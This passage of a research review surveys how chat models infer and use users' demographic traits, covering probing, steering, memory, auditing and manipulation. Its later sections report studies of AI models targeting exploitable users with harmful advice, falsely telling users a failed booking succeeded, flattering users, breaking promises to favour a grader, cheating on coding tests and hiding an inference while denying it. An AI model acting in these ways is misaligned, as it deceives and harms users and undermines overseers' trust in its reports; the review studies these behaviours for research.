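The format may explain part of the difference. The career prompt told GPT-5 to reply with only the job that suited the user, and the sport was the only personal fact it had. A weak association can determine a one-job answer, although it might barely show in a page of advice. The sport could also affect the answer without any guess about gender, for example if people who box appear more often in texts about manual work. Outside researchers can't probe GPT-5's activations, but they could put both a sport and a gender in the memory note.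 If boxing changes the answer because GPT-5 assumes the user is a man, a note that she is a woman should remove most of the effect.

### Comparing the effects before and after post-training

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, provide the missing comparison with base models, though for a different task. They told models to answer as a particular person, not to advise one. Each prompt described someone with a single attribute, such as a high tolerance for risk, and asked for a choice between A and B. The effect of an attribute is the difference it makes to the log-odds of the answer:

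effect = ln(p(A) / p(B)) for one value − ln(p(A) / p(B)) for the other value

For each attribute, the researchers then looked for a gain g that relates the effects before and after post-training:

effect after ≈ g × effect before

If post-training only made a model more or less responsive to personal details in general, it would multiply the effect of every attribute by the same gain. Under the August hypothesis, the gain differs between attributes. Suppose, hypothetically, that the effect of risk tolerance rises from 1 to 2 and the effect of gender falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The best-fitting single gain is 1.7, which predicts a gender effect of 0.85, more than three times the actual value.

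Zhou and colleagues tested 57 attributes in OLMo 3 on three kinds of question (opinions, decisions and social judgments), which gives 171 combinations. Instruction tuning strengthened the attribute's effect on the model's answers in 157 of them, but weakened the effect of gender on all three kinds of question. The model received the same text format before and after tuning, so the format doesn't explain the change.

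Separate gains also predicted the answers to 45 new questions better than a single gain, but the typical error fell only from 1.054 to 1.010 in log-odds. Of the seven pairs of models, only OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5 showed a clear improvement after the researchers corrected for testing several pairs. The uneven changes came mainly from instruction tuning. In three model families, using a single gain for that stage left 63% to 97% of the error that resulted from assuming no change. At the DPO stage, it left only 22% to 31%, so DPO came closer to scaling all the effects by the same factor.

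This is the best evidence here that post-training can reduce the influence of one trait while increasing that of others. But because gender lost influence on every kind of question, it supports a version of the hypothesis in which the effect depends on the trait rather than the topic. The result may also be specific to OLMo 3, since gains taken from the other models predicted its changes poorly. *Whose Norms?* (2026) likewise reports that the effect of post-training depends on the model family. After post-training, Llama and Qwen were more likely to allow for personal preferences.

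### Stereotyped interests and the three senses of an inference

Chat models can encode and use a guess about the user without stating it. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández built 14,000 conversations from templates to test this in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. A simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating a trait, then asked for advice over six rounds. The topics were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

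The researchers trained probes to read the user's traits and asked the models about them directly, with questions such as "What is my race?" To test whether the models used their guesses about these traits, the researchers made indirect requests, such as asking for a story about the user at a festival from their culture.

When users hadn't stated their race, the probe on Gemma classified 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian, compared with 7.4% of those with neutral interests. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The stereotyped group was named in at most 2% of any model's answers to direct questions, but the indirect requests brought out stereotypes for some groups. One of Llama's festival stories, for example, included Korean street food and K-pop.

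Users' interests sometimes influenced the models even when users had stated their gender. When users gave their gender and then discussed interests associated with another gender, the probe on Llama was wrong up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect requests mentioned that other gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

The probe results warrant caution because the researchers trained the probes on introductions that stated the trait outright. Holmov and colleagues found that such probes transfer poorly to natural conversations. Gemma's probe also gave increasingly random readings in neutral conversations. The stories are better evidence that something affected the output, though a story about Korean food could just continue a conversation about Asian food.

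Steering the models toward the trait a user had stated largely corrected them. When users had stated no trait, the researchers steered toward the probe's "no information" category, but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect requests. The "no information" direction evidently did not return the models to a neutral view of the user.

### From activations to film recommendations

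Yan and colleagues measured how closely changes in the activations track changes in the answer. They had GPT-4o write matched pairs of conversations for 50 scenarios. One version contained cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, and the other replaced them with neutral remarks. Each conversation ended with a request for five films.

Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the film recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White users did not change any model's. The researchers measured the distance between the activations for the two versions of a conversation and compared it with how much the plot summaries of the recommended films differed. The correlation reached 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B but was usually weak where the recommendations hardly changed.

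They then tried to suppress the effect by taking the part of an activation that lies along a cue's direction v, which has length 1, and subtracting a multiple of it:

new activation = old activation − α × (v · old activation) × v

If the cue's direction is v = (1, 0), setting α = 1 changes the activation (3, 1) to (0, 1), which removes the cue's component. Setting α = 5 changes the same activation to (−12, 1), which reverses that component and makes it four times as large. The paper's largest effects come from α = 5, so they show what happens when researchers reverse a cue's signal rather than delete it.

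At that strength, the share of films associated with the cued race fell by 9 to 13 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, or about half a film in a list of five. A random direction had almost no effect. Overall, the method changed Qwen's recommendations 2.5 to 9.2 times as much as a prompt to ignore the user's demographics did. In Mistral-7B, the prompt sometimes moved the recommendations toward the stereotype. The method was less selective than the researchers hoped. It clearly reduced the targeted kind of film in seven of 18 tests with two cues at once, and it left the films linked to the other cue unchanged in only three of those seven.

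Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models infer a user's identity before answering. A model might recommend films about Black families to someone who mentions Kwanzaa because the topics are related, and the activation would change in that case too.

A model's representation of its user, including the user's apparent intent, helps predict whether the model will refuse a request, according to *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*.

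### The cue can matter more than the trait

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, conveyed the same trait to a model in six ways. In four, they gave a typical name or stated the trait outright, in either the system prompt or the user's message. In the other two, they supplied an earlier chat written by either a real person or a language model. They collected more than 10 million responses from seven chat models to 1,666 questions, then looked for differences by age, gender and race in eight sets of questions, making 24 comparisons for each type of cue.

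Stating the trait in the user's message led to a significant difference in 20 of the 24 comparisons, earlier chats by real people in nine, and names in the system prompt in only one. A researcher who used only explicit statements could therefore conclude that models almost always treat groups differently, while one who used only names in the system prompt could conclude that they hardly ever do. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* supports this with the finding that responses to different groups with the same cue were more alike than responses to the same group with different cues.

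Even the nine differences for real chats may not come from the users' traits. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations per group and did not control their topics. If two of the five conversations by older users were about illness, the models could give older users different medical advice without representing their age. Collecting millions of responses doesn't solve this problem, because they all come from the same few conversations.

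The results by topic don't fit the August hypothesis well. Medical advice was among the areas that varied most, with significant differences in 10 of 18 comparisons, compared with three for political questions. When users said they were older, the models told them to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often and recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher. The medical difference might be justified, because the same symptom can be more dangerous at 70 than at 25. These models were older and mostly smaller than those in the August study, so models with newer post-training might behave differently.

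In the 2026 study of real conversations by Neplenbroek and colleagues, topics other than job searches also affected salary advice. The models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets. The topic alone, without any guess about class, could explain Gemini's extra $2,500 for the user who mentioned Aspen. In the study, telling the models not to base their advice on the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

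### Memory makes a guess last

A model's guess about a user normally ends with the conversation, because the model computes its activations from the text in its context. Memory can carry the guess into later conversations by saving notes and adding them to the context. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI extended its memory to draw on all past conversations.

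*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such memories from inferences. If a user asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, the request is a memory, while the conclusion that she has a health problem or feels pressure to keep working is an inference. A stored request lets the model draw the same inference again in every new conversation. If the software stores the inference itself, a guess becomes a stated trait, and a wrong guess can persist until someone corrects it. It is uncertain how much this would change the answers, because stated traits had the most influence in Weeber and colleagues' study when they were in the user's own message, and products often put memories in the system prompt.

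Monteiro and colleagues studied how people react to such inferences, using a tool they built to generate them from a person's exported ChatGPT history. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They judged 77% of the inferences accurate, and their average comfort was 3.97 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort averaged 4.82 for the inferences that participants found least intrusive and least surprising, and 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising.

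Some of the uncomfortable inferences were wrong. In one case, a participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Others were correct but sensitive, such as one about legal records related to a participant's gender identity.

Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference, averaging 3.75 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. The sample was small, and the participants knew AI well and were willing to upload their chats, so other people may be less comfortable. They rated inferences made by the researchers' tool, which may differ from those ChatGPT made when it answered them.

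Keeping a stored profile secret doesn't fully protect it, because the profile affects what an assistant does. If a personal agent keeps choosing vegetarian restaurants, the people it deals with can guess why. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outsider could learn this way. On a scale from 0 to 1, their method scored 0.619 at recovering information about the user, compared with 0.100 for the best existing method. On three commercial memory services it scored 0.500, counting only facts that the researchers had confirmed were still stored. The strongest defense they tested reduced the leakage but also made the agents less useful.

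### What personalization gained with real users

Personalization could justify some of these risks if it made answers much better. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 people who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they preferred each model's first response. Chance would give 25%.

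| Model | Chosen as best |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on PRISM ratings, with adjustments for each user | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| Ordinary Llama chat model | 22.0% |
| Llama with a description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% |

Each participant's individual adjustment was a short vector learned from their past ratings. These adjustments added only 3.3 percentage points to the gain from the pooled ratings, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Most of the benefit came from learning what people in general preferred.

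Participants preferred answers with no personalization to answers written with a description of the user in the prompt. Some descriptions contained only demographic facts, while others also summarized the person's past conversations and preferences. The answers written with descriptions were less popular partly because they were the shortest, and participants tended to choose longer ones. The fine-tuned models wrote the longest answers and were more sycophantic, so their popularity doesn't prove that they served people better.

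The comparison covers only small and medium-sized Llama models, and a stronger model might make better use of a description. But the results give little support to the idea that knowing a user's age or gender is enough to improve an answer. Participants also found it more acceptable for methods to use their ratings or stated preferences (an average of 74 out of 100) than to infer what they want from their demographics, chat history or psychology (53).

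Personalization may also change how people use a chatbot over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot could draw on earlier sessions, another had the participant's survey answers, and a third had no personal information. Repeated use had more effect than personalization on how close participants felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it. Personalization still led to some differences in how people shared information and sought advice. The personalized versions used what participants had told them, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of inferred traits.

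### Age prediction is a separate system

A chat model's guess about a user's age is different from the age prediction some companies apply to accounts. OpenAI began introducing such a system for ChatGPT's consumer accounts in January 2026. It estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age. If the system estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT applies extra safeguards. Misclassified adults can verify their age.

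The chat model and the account system can infer different ages for the same user. If a mother pastes in her son's homework question, the chat model may explain it as if to a child, while the account system still classifies her as an adult based on months of activity. Researchers therefore can't tell which safeguards apply to her account by probing the chat model's activations for "child", or use the account system's accuracy to measure how well the chat model infers age.

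If a company tells the chat model that an account belongs to a teenager, the model no longer has to infer the user's age. Researchers studying a commercial assistant from the outside would then have trouble telling whether a simpler or more cautious answer came from the model's own inference or from the company's classification of the account. With an open model, they control the whole prompt and can rule out the company's classification.

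## How training on approval rewards reading the user, and when it becomes manipulation

Preference training can reward a model for working out who is asking, and we can see from the training objective when doing so increases the reward. The same incentive can produce flattery or manipulation if some people approve of answers that harm them.

### When a guess about the user pays off

For each message x, preference training looks for the probabilities π(y | x) of the possible answers y that maximize

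Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here r is the reward, π₀ is the model before this stage, and KL is the divergence between the two. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution, which in this notation is

best π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with higher rewards become more likely, and a smaller β allows a larger change.

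Now suppose the reward also depends on the kind of user, u. The model sees only the message, so the best it can do is maximize the expected reward:

R(x, y) = Σ P(u | x) × r(x, y, u)

The term P(u | x) is a guess about the user, so two people who ask the same question should get different answers if their messages suggest different kinds of user.

In an invented example, beginners and experts are equally common. An answer written for the right kind of user earns a reward of 1, one written for the wrong kind earns 0, and a generic answer earns 0.6. If a message makes it 80% likely that the user is a beginner, the answer written for beginners has an expected reward of 0.8 and beats the generic one. The table shows the best probability of giving each answer for β = 0.1 if the earlier model gave all three equally often.

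| Chance that the user is a beginner | Beginner's answer | Generic answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 60% | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 80% | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |

Guessing earns a higher average reward than answering generically when the guess is more than 60% likely to be right. This threshold applies to each message, not to the model's overall accuracy. Suppose a fifth of messages allow a guess that is right 90% of the time, and the rest contain no clues. If the model guessed on every message, it would be right at most 58% of the time. But if it guesses only on the clear messages and answers the others generically, its average reward is 0.66, compared with 0.6 for answering every message generically.

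The argument shows that training can reward a model for using a guess about the user, not that the guess itself becomes more accurate.

### When the reward model doesn't know who is rating

A reward model usually receives the conversation but no other information about the person who rated it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks answers by how often each one beats the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This ranking reflects how many people prefer an answer, but it can leave out how much the difference matters to them.

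In the invented example, this lowers the threshold at which training rewards guessing from 60% to 50%. If 55% of the people who send a certain kind of message are beginners, and everyone picks the answer they value more, the beginner's answer wins 55% of its comparisons. The generic answer wins 50%, because each kind of user prefers it to one of the other two answers. The reward model therefore scores the beginner's answer higher, although the generic one has the higher expected reward (0.6 against 0.55).

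Even when the rater's identity is hidden, training still rewards the model for reading the user if the message contains clues. If it contains none, the reward model gives higher scores to whatever the majority prefers, which encourages the model to treat every user as typical. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. These users prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which are US grants for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less, even though the few students who need the grants lose far more than the others gain.

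Paid raters who judge someone else's conversation can reward only what they think the user would want, so the model may learn the raters' stereotypes of beginners instead of what beginners find useful.

### Does training on approval teach flattery?

The formula also applies to agreement with false claims. Suppose a model agrees with them 20% of the time, agreeing earns 0.1 more reward than correcting the user, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.1/0.1) ≈ 2.7, which raises the rate to about 40%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would still agree less than 3% of the time afterward. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the effect almost disappears if the model was confident before training regardless of what the user believes.

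Human ratings favor agreement, but not by much. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For false claims on moral and personal matters, raters in Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favored the less agreeable one.

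Much of the flattery also seems to exist before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three families of open models at each stage of training. The instruction-tuned models already had at least 92% of the preference-trained models' scores. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3:

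| Test | Base | Instruction tuning | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |

The largest rise in agreement after instruction tuning came in the final stage, which Yang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Agreement can therefore change even when the reward doesn't depend on the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reported a much larger rise at the DPO stage for an OLMo 3 model of the same size, so the result depends heavily on the test.

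In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest that two behaviors with different origins may explain such conflicts. They measured how far a claim in the prompt shifted the probabilities of a model's answers. Every base model they tested already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. But when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answers, and every post-trained version gave in more often than its base model. This conflicts with the first row of the table, where the base model gives in most, perhaps partly because Yang and colleagues' test used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations.

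In most of these tests the user states an opinion, so a model can agree without inferring anything. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested a case where the model has to infer the opinion. Thirty-eight people used a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, then rated how well its explanations of political topics matched their own views. Access to the earlier conversations brought the explanations closer to a participant's views only if the model could infer those views accurately. The ratings then rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. Inferring a user's views more accurately can therefore make a model's flattery more effective, though an explanation that matches someone's politics may still be fair.

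Context about the user can also increase agreement for other reasons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. But a conversation with a different invented person also raised it, so part of the effect of personal context does not depend on having information about the right user.

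### A model that learned whom to exploit

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on approval. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with new conversations.

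In one setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, smoking or violence. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful habit, while others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and continued to treat the others appropriately. In another setting, where a booking tool always failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded.

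The 2% result depended on strong clues. Background notes described the exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Suppose, as in the invented example, that exploitation increases expected reward only when the user is at least 60% likely to be exploitable. If 2% of users are exploitable, a clue would have to be about 74 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise the likelihood to 60%. If 50% are, it would need to be only 1.5 times as common.

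The researchers also tried less obvious clues, this time making half of the users exploitable. In one version, the only clue was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and it learned faster than when the notes described exploitable users as gullible. It therefore needed only a clue that predicted the rating, not an understanding of vulnerability. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and, because it misjudged some users, in 20% of conversations with people who would never have rewarded the behavior.

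Two remedies fell short. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, which could make a harmful model look safe. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by bringing up the weather.

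The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce selective harm, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in real products. The researchers built the exploitable users' preferences into the simulation, and the model is small and old by current standards. They measured its behavior but did not probe its activations. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually knows nothing about them. Raters who hold the conversations themselves are an exception.

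### Real ratings and the GPT-4o update

No study appears to have repeated this training with real users, which Williams and colleagues considered too costly and possibly unethical. But there is evidence that real users sometimes approve of answers that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, and flagged the conversations with the potential to disempower the user. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. This doesn't show that the answers harmed anyone, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

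OpenAI had already seen such ratings change how a product behaved. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, including ones to memory and training data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It noted that memory sometimes made flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

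The tests before release had also relied on approval. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's account supports the idea that users' ratings can favor flattery, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because several changes happened at once. It also doesn't show that the model targeted vulnerable people, since a model can get more thumbs-up ratings by flattering everyone, without inferring anything about them.

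### Pleasing the grader instead of the user

When users' ratings are the reward, a model earns reward by pleasing the user. If a program grades the answer instead, for example by running tests on code, an answer that pleases the user can still score badly. The model may then learn to represent what the grader rewards, which is different from representing the user because the grader is a program and didn't write the message.

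In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models side with the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

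grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Without the second copy, a model might use the grader's style only because it assumes users want it too.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3, all from before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly over both users and OpenAI's leadership. How much they favored users or leadership over the other changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

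The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

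| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. When the model learned that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise much more often.

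To check the method, the researchers tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The check worked less well on a model they had trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests. The trend also comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

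The "users" in these documents were programmers in general, so the study doesn't show whether the models became better or worse at reading an individual. The study also complicates research on what models infer about their users, because a model may assume a message comes from an evaluator, as Claude may have done with safety researchers.

### Would an informed user endorse it?

We can separate helpful adaptation from manipulation by asking whether the user would still endorse the answer after learning what the model had inferred about them, how that inference changed the answer, and what the answer left out.

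A pharmacist would probably endorse getting a more technical answer. Someone who wanted to know whether their business plan was good would probably not endorse being flattered because the model inferred that they were insecure. The model manipulates a user when it uses an inference about them to steer what they believe or do in a way they would reject if they understood it, such as telling a lonely user that their friends don't understand them so that they will keep chatting. Flattery can also be manipulation, for example when it persuades someone to invest their savings in a bad plan.

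Bhattacharjee and colleagues test for flattery by checking whether the model agrees with something it should have corrected or qualified. Their test is easier to apply, but it misses manipulation that involves no agreement. The booking chatbot's remark about bad weather could be true, yet the user would object on learning that the chatbot made it to hide a failed booking. Asking what an informed user would endorse covers this case, and it doesn't require knowing whether the model intended anything.

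The criterion works less well for users who know that a chatbot is flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes someone who describes the flattery as manipulation and adds, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." A lonely woman might show a chatbot a poem every evening, knowing that it praises everything and has inferred she is lonely, and still want the praise. She would endorse each reply, so each one would meet the criterion. Six months later, she might have stopped showing her poems to friends and wish the chatbot had been more honest.

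A better criterion is whether she would have approved before the habit formed, if someone had described the whole pattern and its likely effects. Her approval in the moment may come from a dependence the replies created, and relying only on her view afterward would condemn any comfort that happened to turn out badly. She might accept praise after a bad day but reject six months of it. Each reply would then be acceptable on its own, but the pattern would be manipulative, at least if the chatbot kept using her loneliness to bring her back. If she would have accepted the whole pattern, calling it manipulation would override her informed choice.

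Nobody can know for certain what she would have said, and the model's own guess is unreliable. When Williams and colleagues had their trained therapy chatbot reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Users give a thumbs-up without knowing what the model inferred or left out, so that can't settle the question either. Researchers could describe such patterns to people who haven't yet formed the habit and ask which ones they would accept.

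## Auditing a model for hidden inferences

Suppose customers suspect that a bank's chatbot gives more cautious investment advice to people who seem working-class. To test this, an auditor writes two versions of a message from a user who has inherited $10,000, earns $60,000 a year, has no debts, has six months' expenses saved, and asks how much to invest in shares. In one version the user heard about index funds from a friend at the sailing club, and in the other from a friend in the bowling league. The finances are identical, so they can't justify different advice.

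The table compares three ways to investigate.

| Method | Access it needs | What a positive result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Ordinary chat | The model can produce a guess about the user's class | Guesses it won't state, and whether a guess affects the advice |
| Changing one cue | Ordinary chat, with many conversations | The cue changes the advice | Whether inferred class is the reason, and the effects of untested cues |
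| Reading and steering activations | The model's weights, or the company's help | Class can be read, and altering its representation changes the advice | Class information in a form the probe doesn't detect, and how often it matters in ordinary use |

### Asking the model

The auditor should ask the model about the user's class only after it has given its advice, because the question could prompt an inference that then affects the advice. Even a clear reply is weak evidence of whether the model's view of the user's class influenced the advice. In the August study, Gemini's guesses about two users' incomes were far apart, but its salary recommendations were nearly the same.

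A model may also fail to state something that a probe can detect. One researcher tested this for age in Llama-3.2-3B, using 600 of the Harvard group's role-played conversations. Some probes identified the user's age group with about 95% accuracy. When asked to choose between child, adolescent, adult and older adult, the model overwhelmingly answered "child", regardless of the user's age. The researcher then gave each age group a random six-character code and told the model to include the code for the user's group in its reply. Accuracy was again low, and highest for children. Steering the model toward the user's true age group made both kinds of answer more accurate.

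The researcher concluded that the model represents age but has trouble reporting it or using it in a further step. This gap may be smaller than it looks. Word counts alone can identify age in these role-played conversations, so the probes may have detected wording rather than an inference. The question also listed "child" first, and the scoring counted only the first group named in a reply, so a reply that repeated the options would count as "child". The codes avoid this problem, but a small model may be bad at following such instructions. The steering result is also inconclusive, because steering toward the correct group supplies the answer.

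The same researcher tested what happens when a second person takes over the conversation. If the newcomer announced the change, the probe's reading switched almost immediately. Otherwise, the switch took up to two exchanges on average. A mention of the sailing club might also lose its influence after a few more messages, so the auditor should vary the number of messages between the mention and the investment question.

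### Changing one cue

Comparing the two versions of the message tests the advice directly. Suppose the auditor writes 100 such pairs, each with different wording and circumstances, and the model recommends investing an average of $6,000 in the sailing versions and $5,200 in the bowling versions. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of $2,000, the uncertainty in the average difference is

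standard error = 2,000 / √100 = $200

The $800 gap is four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With only 10 pairs, the standard error would be about $630, so the gap could easily be chance. Running one pair 100 times would not help much, because it would measure only the model's response to that pair.

The auditor also needs an edit unrelated to class, such as replacing a choir with a chess club. If this edit changes the recommendation by $700, the model is probably sensitive to any irrelevant detail.

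*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes a large test of this kind, in which 13 models acted as personal agents for users with different levels of wealth. Eight of them recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with usable trials. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at 0.85 standard deviations overall ($198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance). Among the more capable models, it was smallest for GPT-5.5, at 0.26 standard deviations.

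The researchers also withheld one kind of personal information at a time. Withholding financial information sharply reduced the gap in most cases, while withholding information about employment, health, life events or demographics usually left it unchanged or widened it. The agents therefore seem to have relied mainly on financial information, and much less on indirect clues to users' wealth. An auditor without access to activations can use the same approach to narrow down the source of a difference.

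In the invented example, an $800 gap still wouldn't prove that the model inferred class, because texts about sailing clubs may mention investing more often. The auditor could try other cues, such as the user's school, their parents' jobs or the shops the user goes to. If cues with little in common besides class all shift the advice in the same direction, class becomes a more likely explanation.

### Reading and steering activations

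With access to the model's weights, the auditor can train a probe for class on other conversations and check whether it separates the sailing and bowling versions. But the model may not use the information the probe detects, as Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, so the auditor also has to change the representation and check whether the advice changes.

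Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did this with 30 questions whose answers might depend on the user's class. They steered Llama-2-Chat-13B to treat the user as having high and then low socioeconomic status, and asked GPT-4 which answer was meant for which user. GPT-4 was right for 97% of the questions, where guessing would give 50%. Steering could also make the chatbot say something false. When asked about travel to Hawaii, it originally suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

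These were strong pushes at ten layers, so they don't show that a remark about bowling would have the same effect. A better test uses a push the size of the difference between the two conversations. Let v be the class direction, with length 1, and let s be an activation's position along it. The auditor changes the sailing conversation like this:

new activation = old activation + (s for bowling − s for sailing) × v

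If the recommended investment falls from $6,000 to $5,400, the edit has reproduced $600 of the $800 gap, or 75%. An edit of the same size in a random direction should leave the recommendation near $6,000. This comparison combines the two links in Chen and colleagues' mediation analysis by testing whether the change the cue causes in the activations also causes the change in the advice.

The auditor should find the direction using cues other than hobbies. Otherwise, the direction may represent sailing instead of class. An edit that has no effect is only weak evidence that the model ignores class. The model may represent class along another direction, or later layers may recover class from the original message, as probably happened when Choi and colleagues edited a single layer.

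### When training hides an inference

Suppose the bank's developers notice the chatbot writing "since you probably come from a modest background" and train it to stop. In simplified form, the training maximizes

approval of the advice − penalty for stating the inference

The model can avoid the penalty entirely by leaving out the sentence. The penalty doesn't depend on how much the model tells the user to invest, so it doesn't train the model to change that amount. If users who seem working-class tend to approve of cautious advice, the training even rewards the model for continuing to use its guess. The inference might still weaken if the same parts of the network produce both the sentence and the advice.

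In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model to use a user's gender while denying that they knew it. They trained the copies on 500 examples in which the user's gender was relevant to the answer. One copy's examples all had answers that suited a woman, and another's all had answers that suited a man. Further examples taught the models to deny knowing the user's gender. On new questions with two possible answers, the copies chose the one that suited the assumed gender about as often as the original model did when it was told the gender. When asked directly, they said they had no information about the user's gender.

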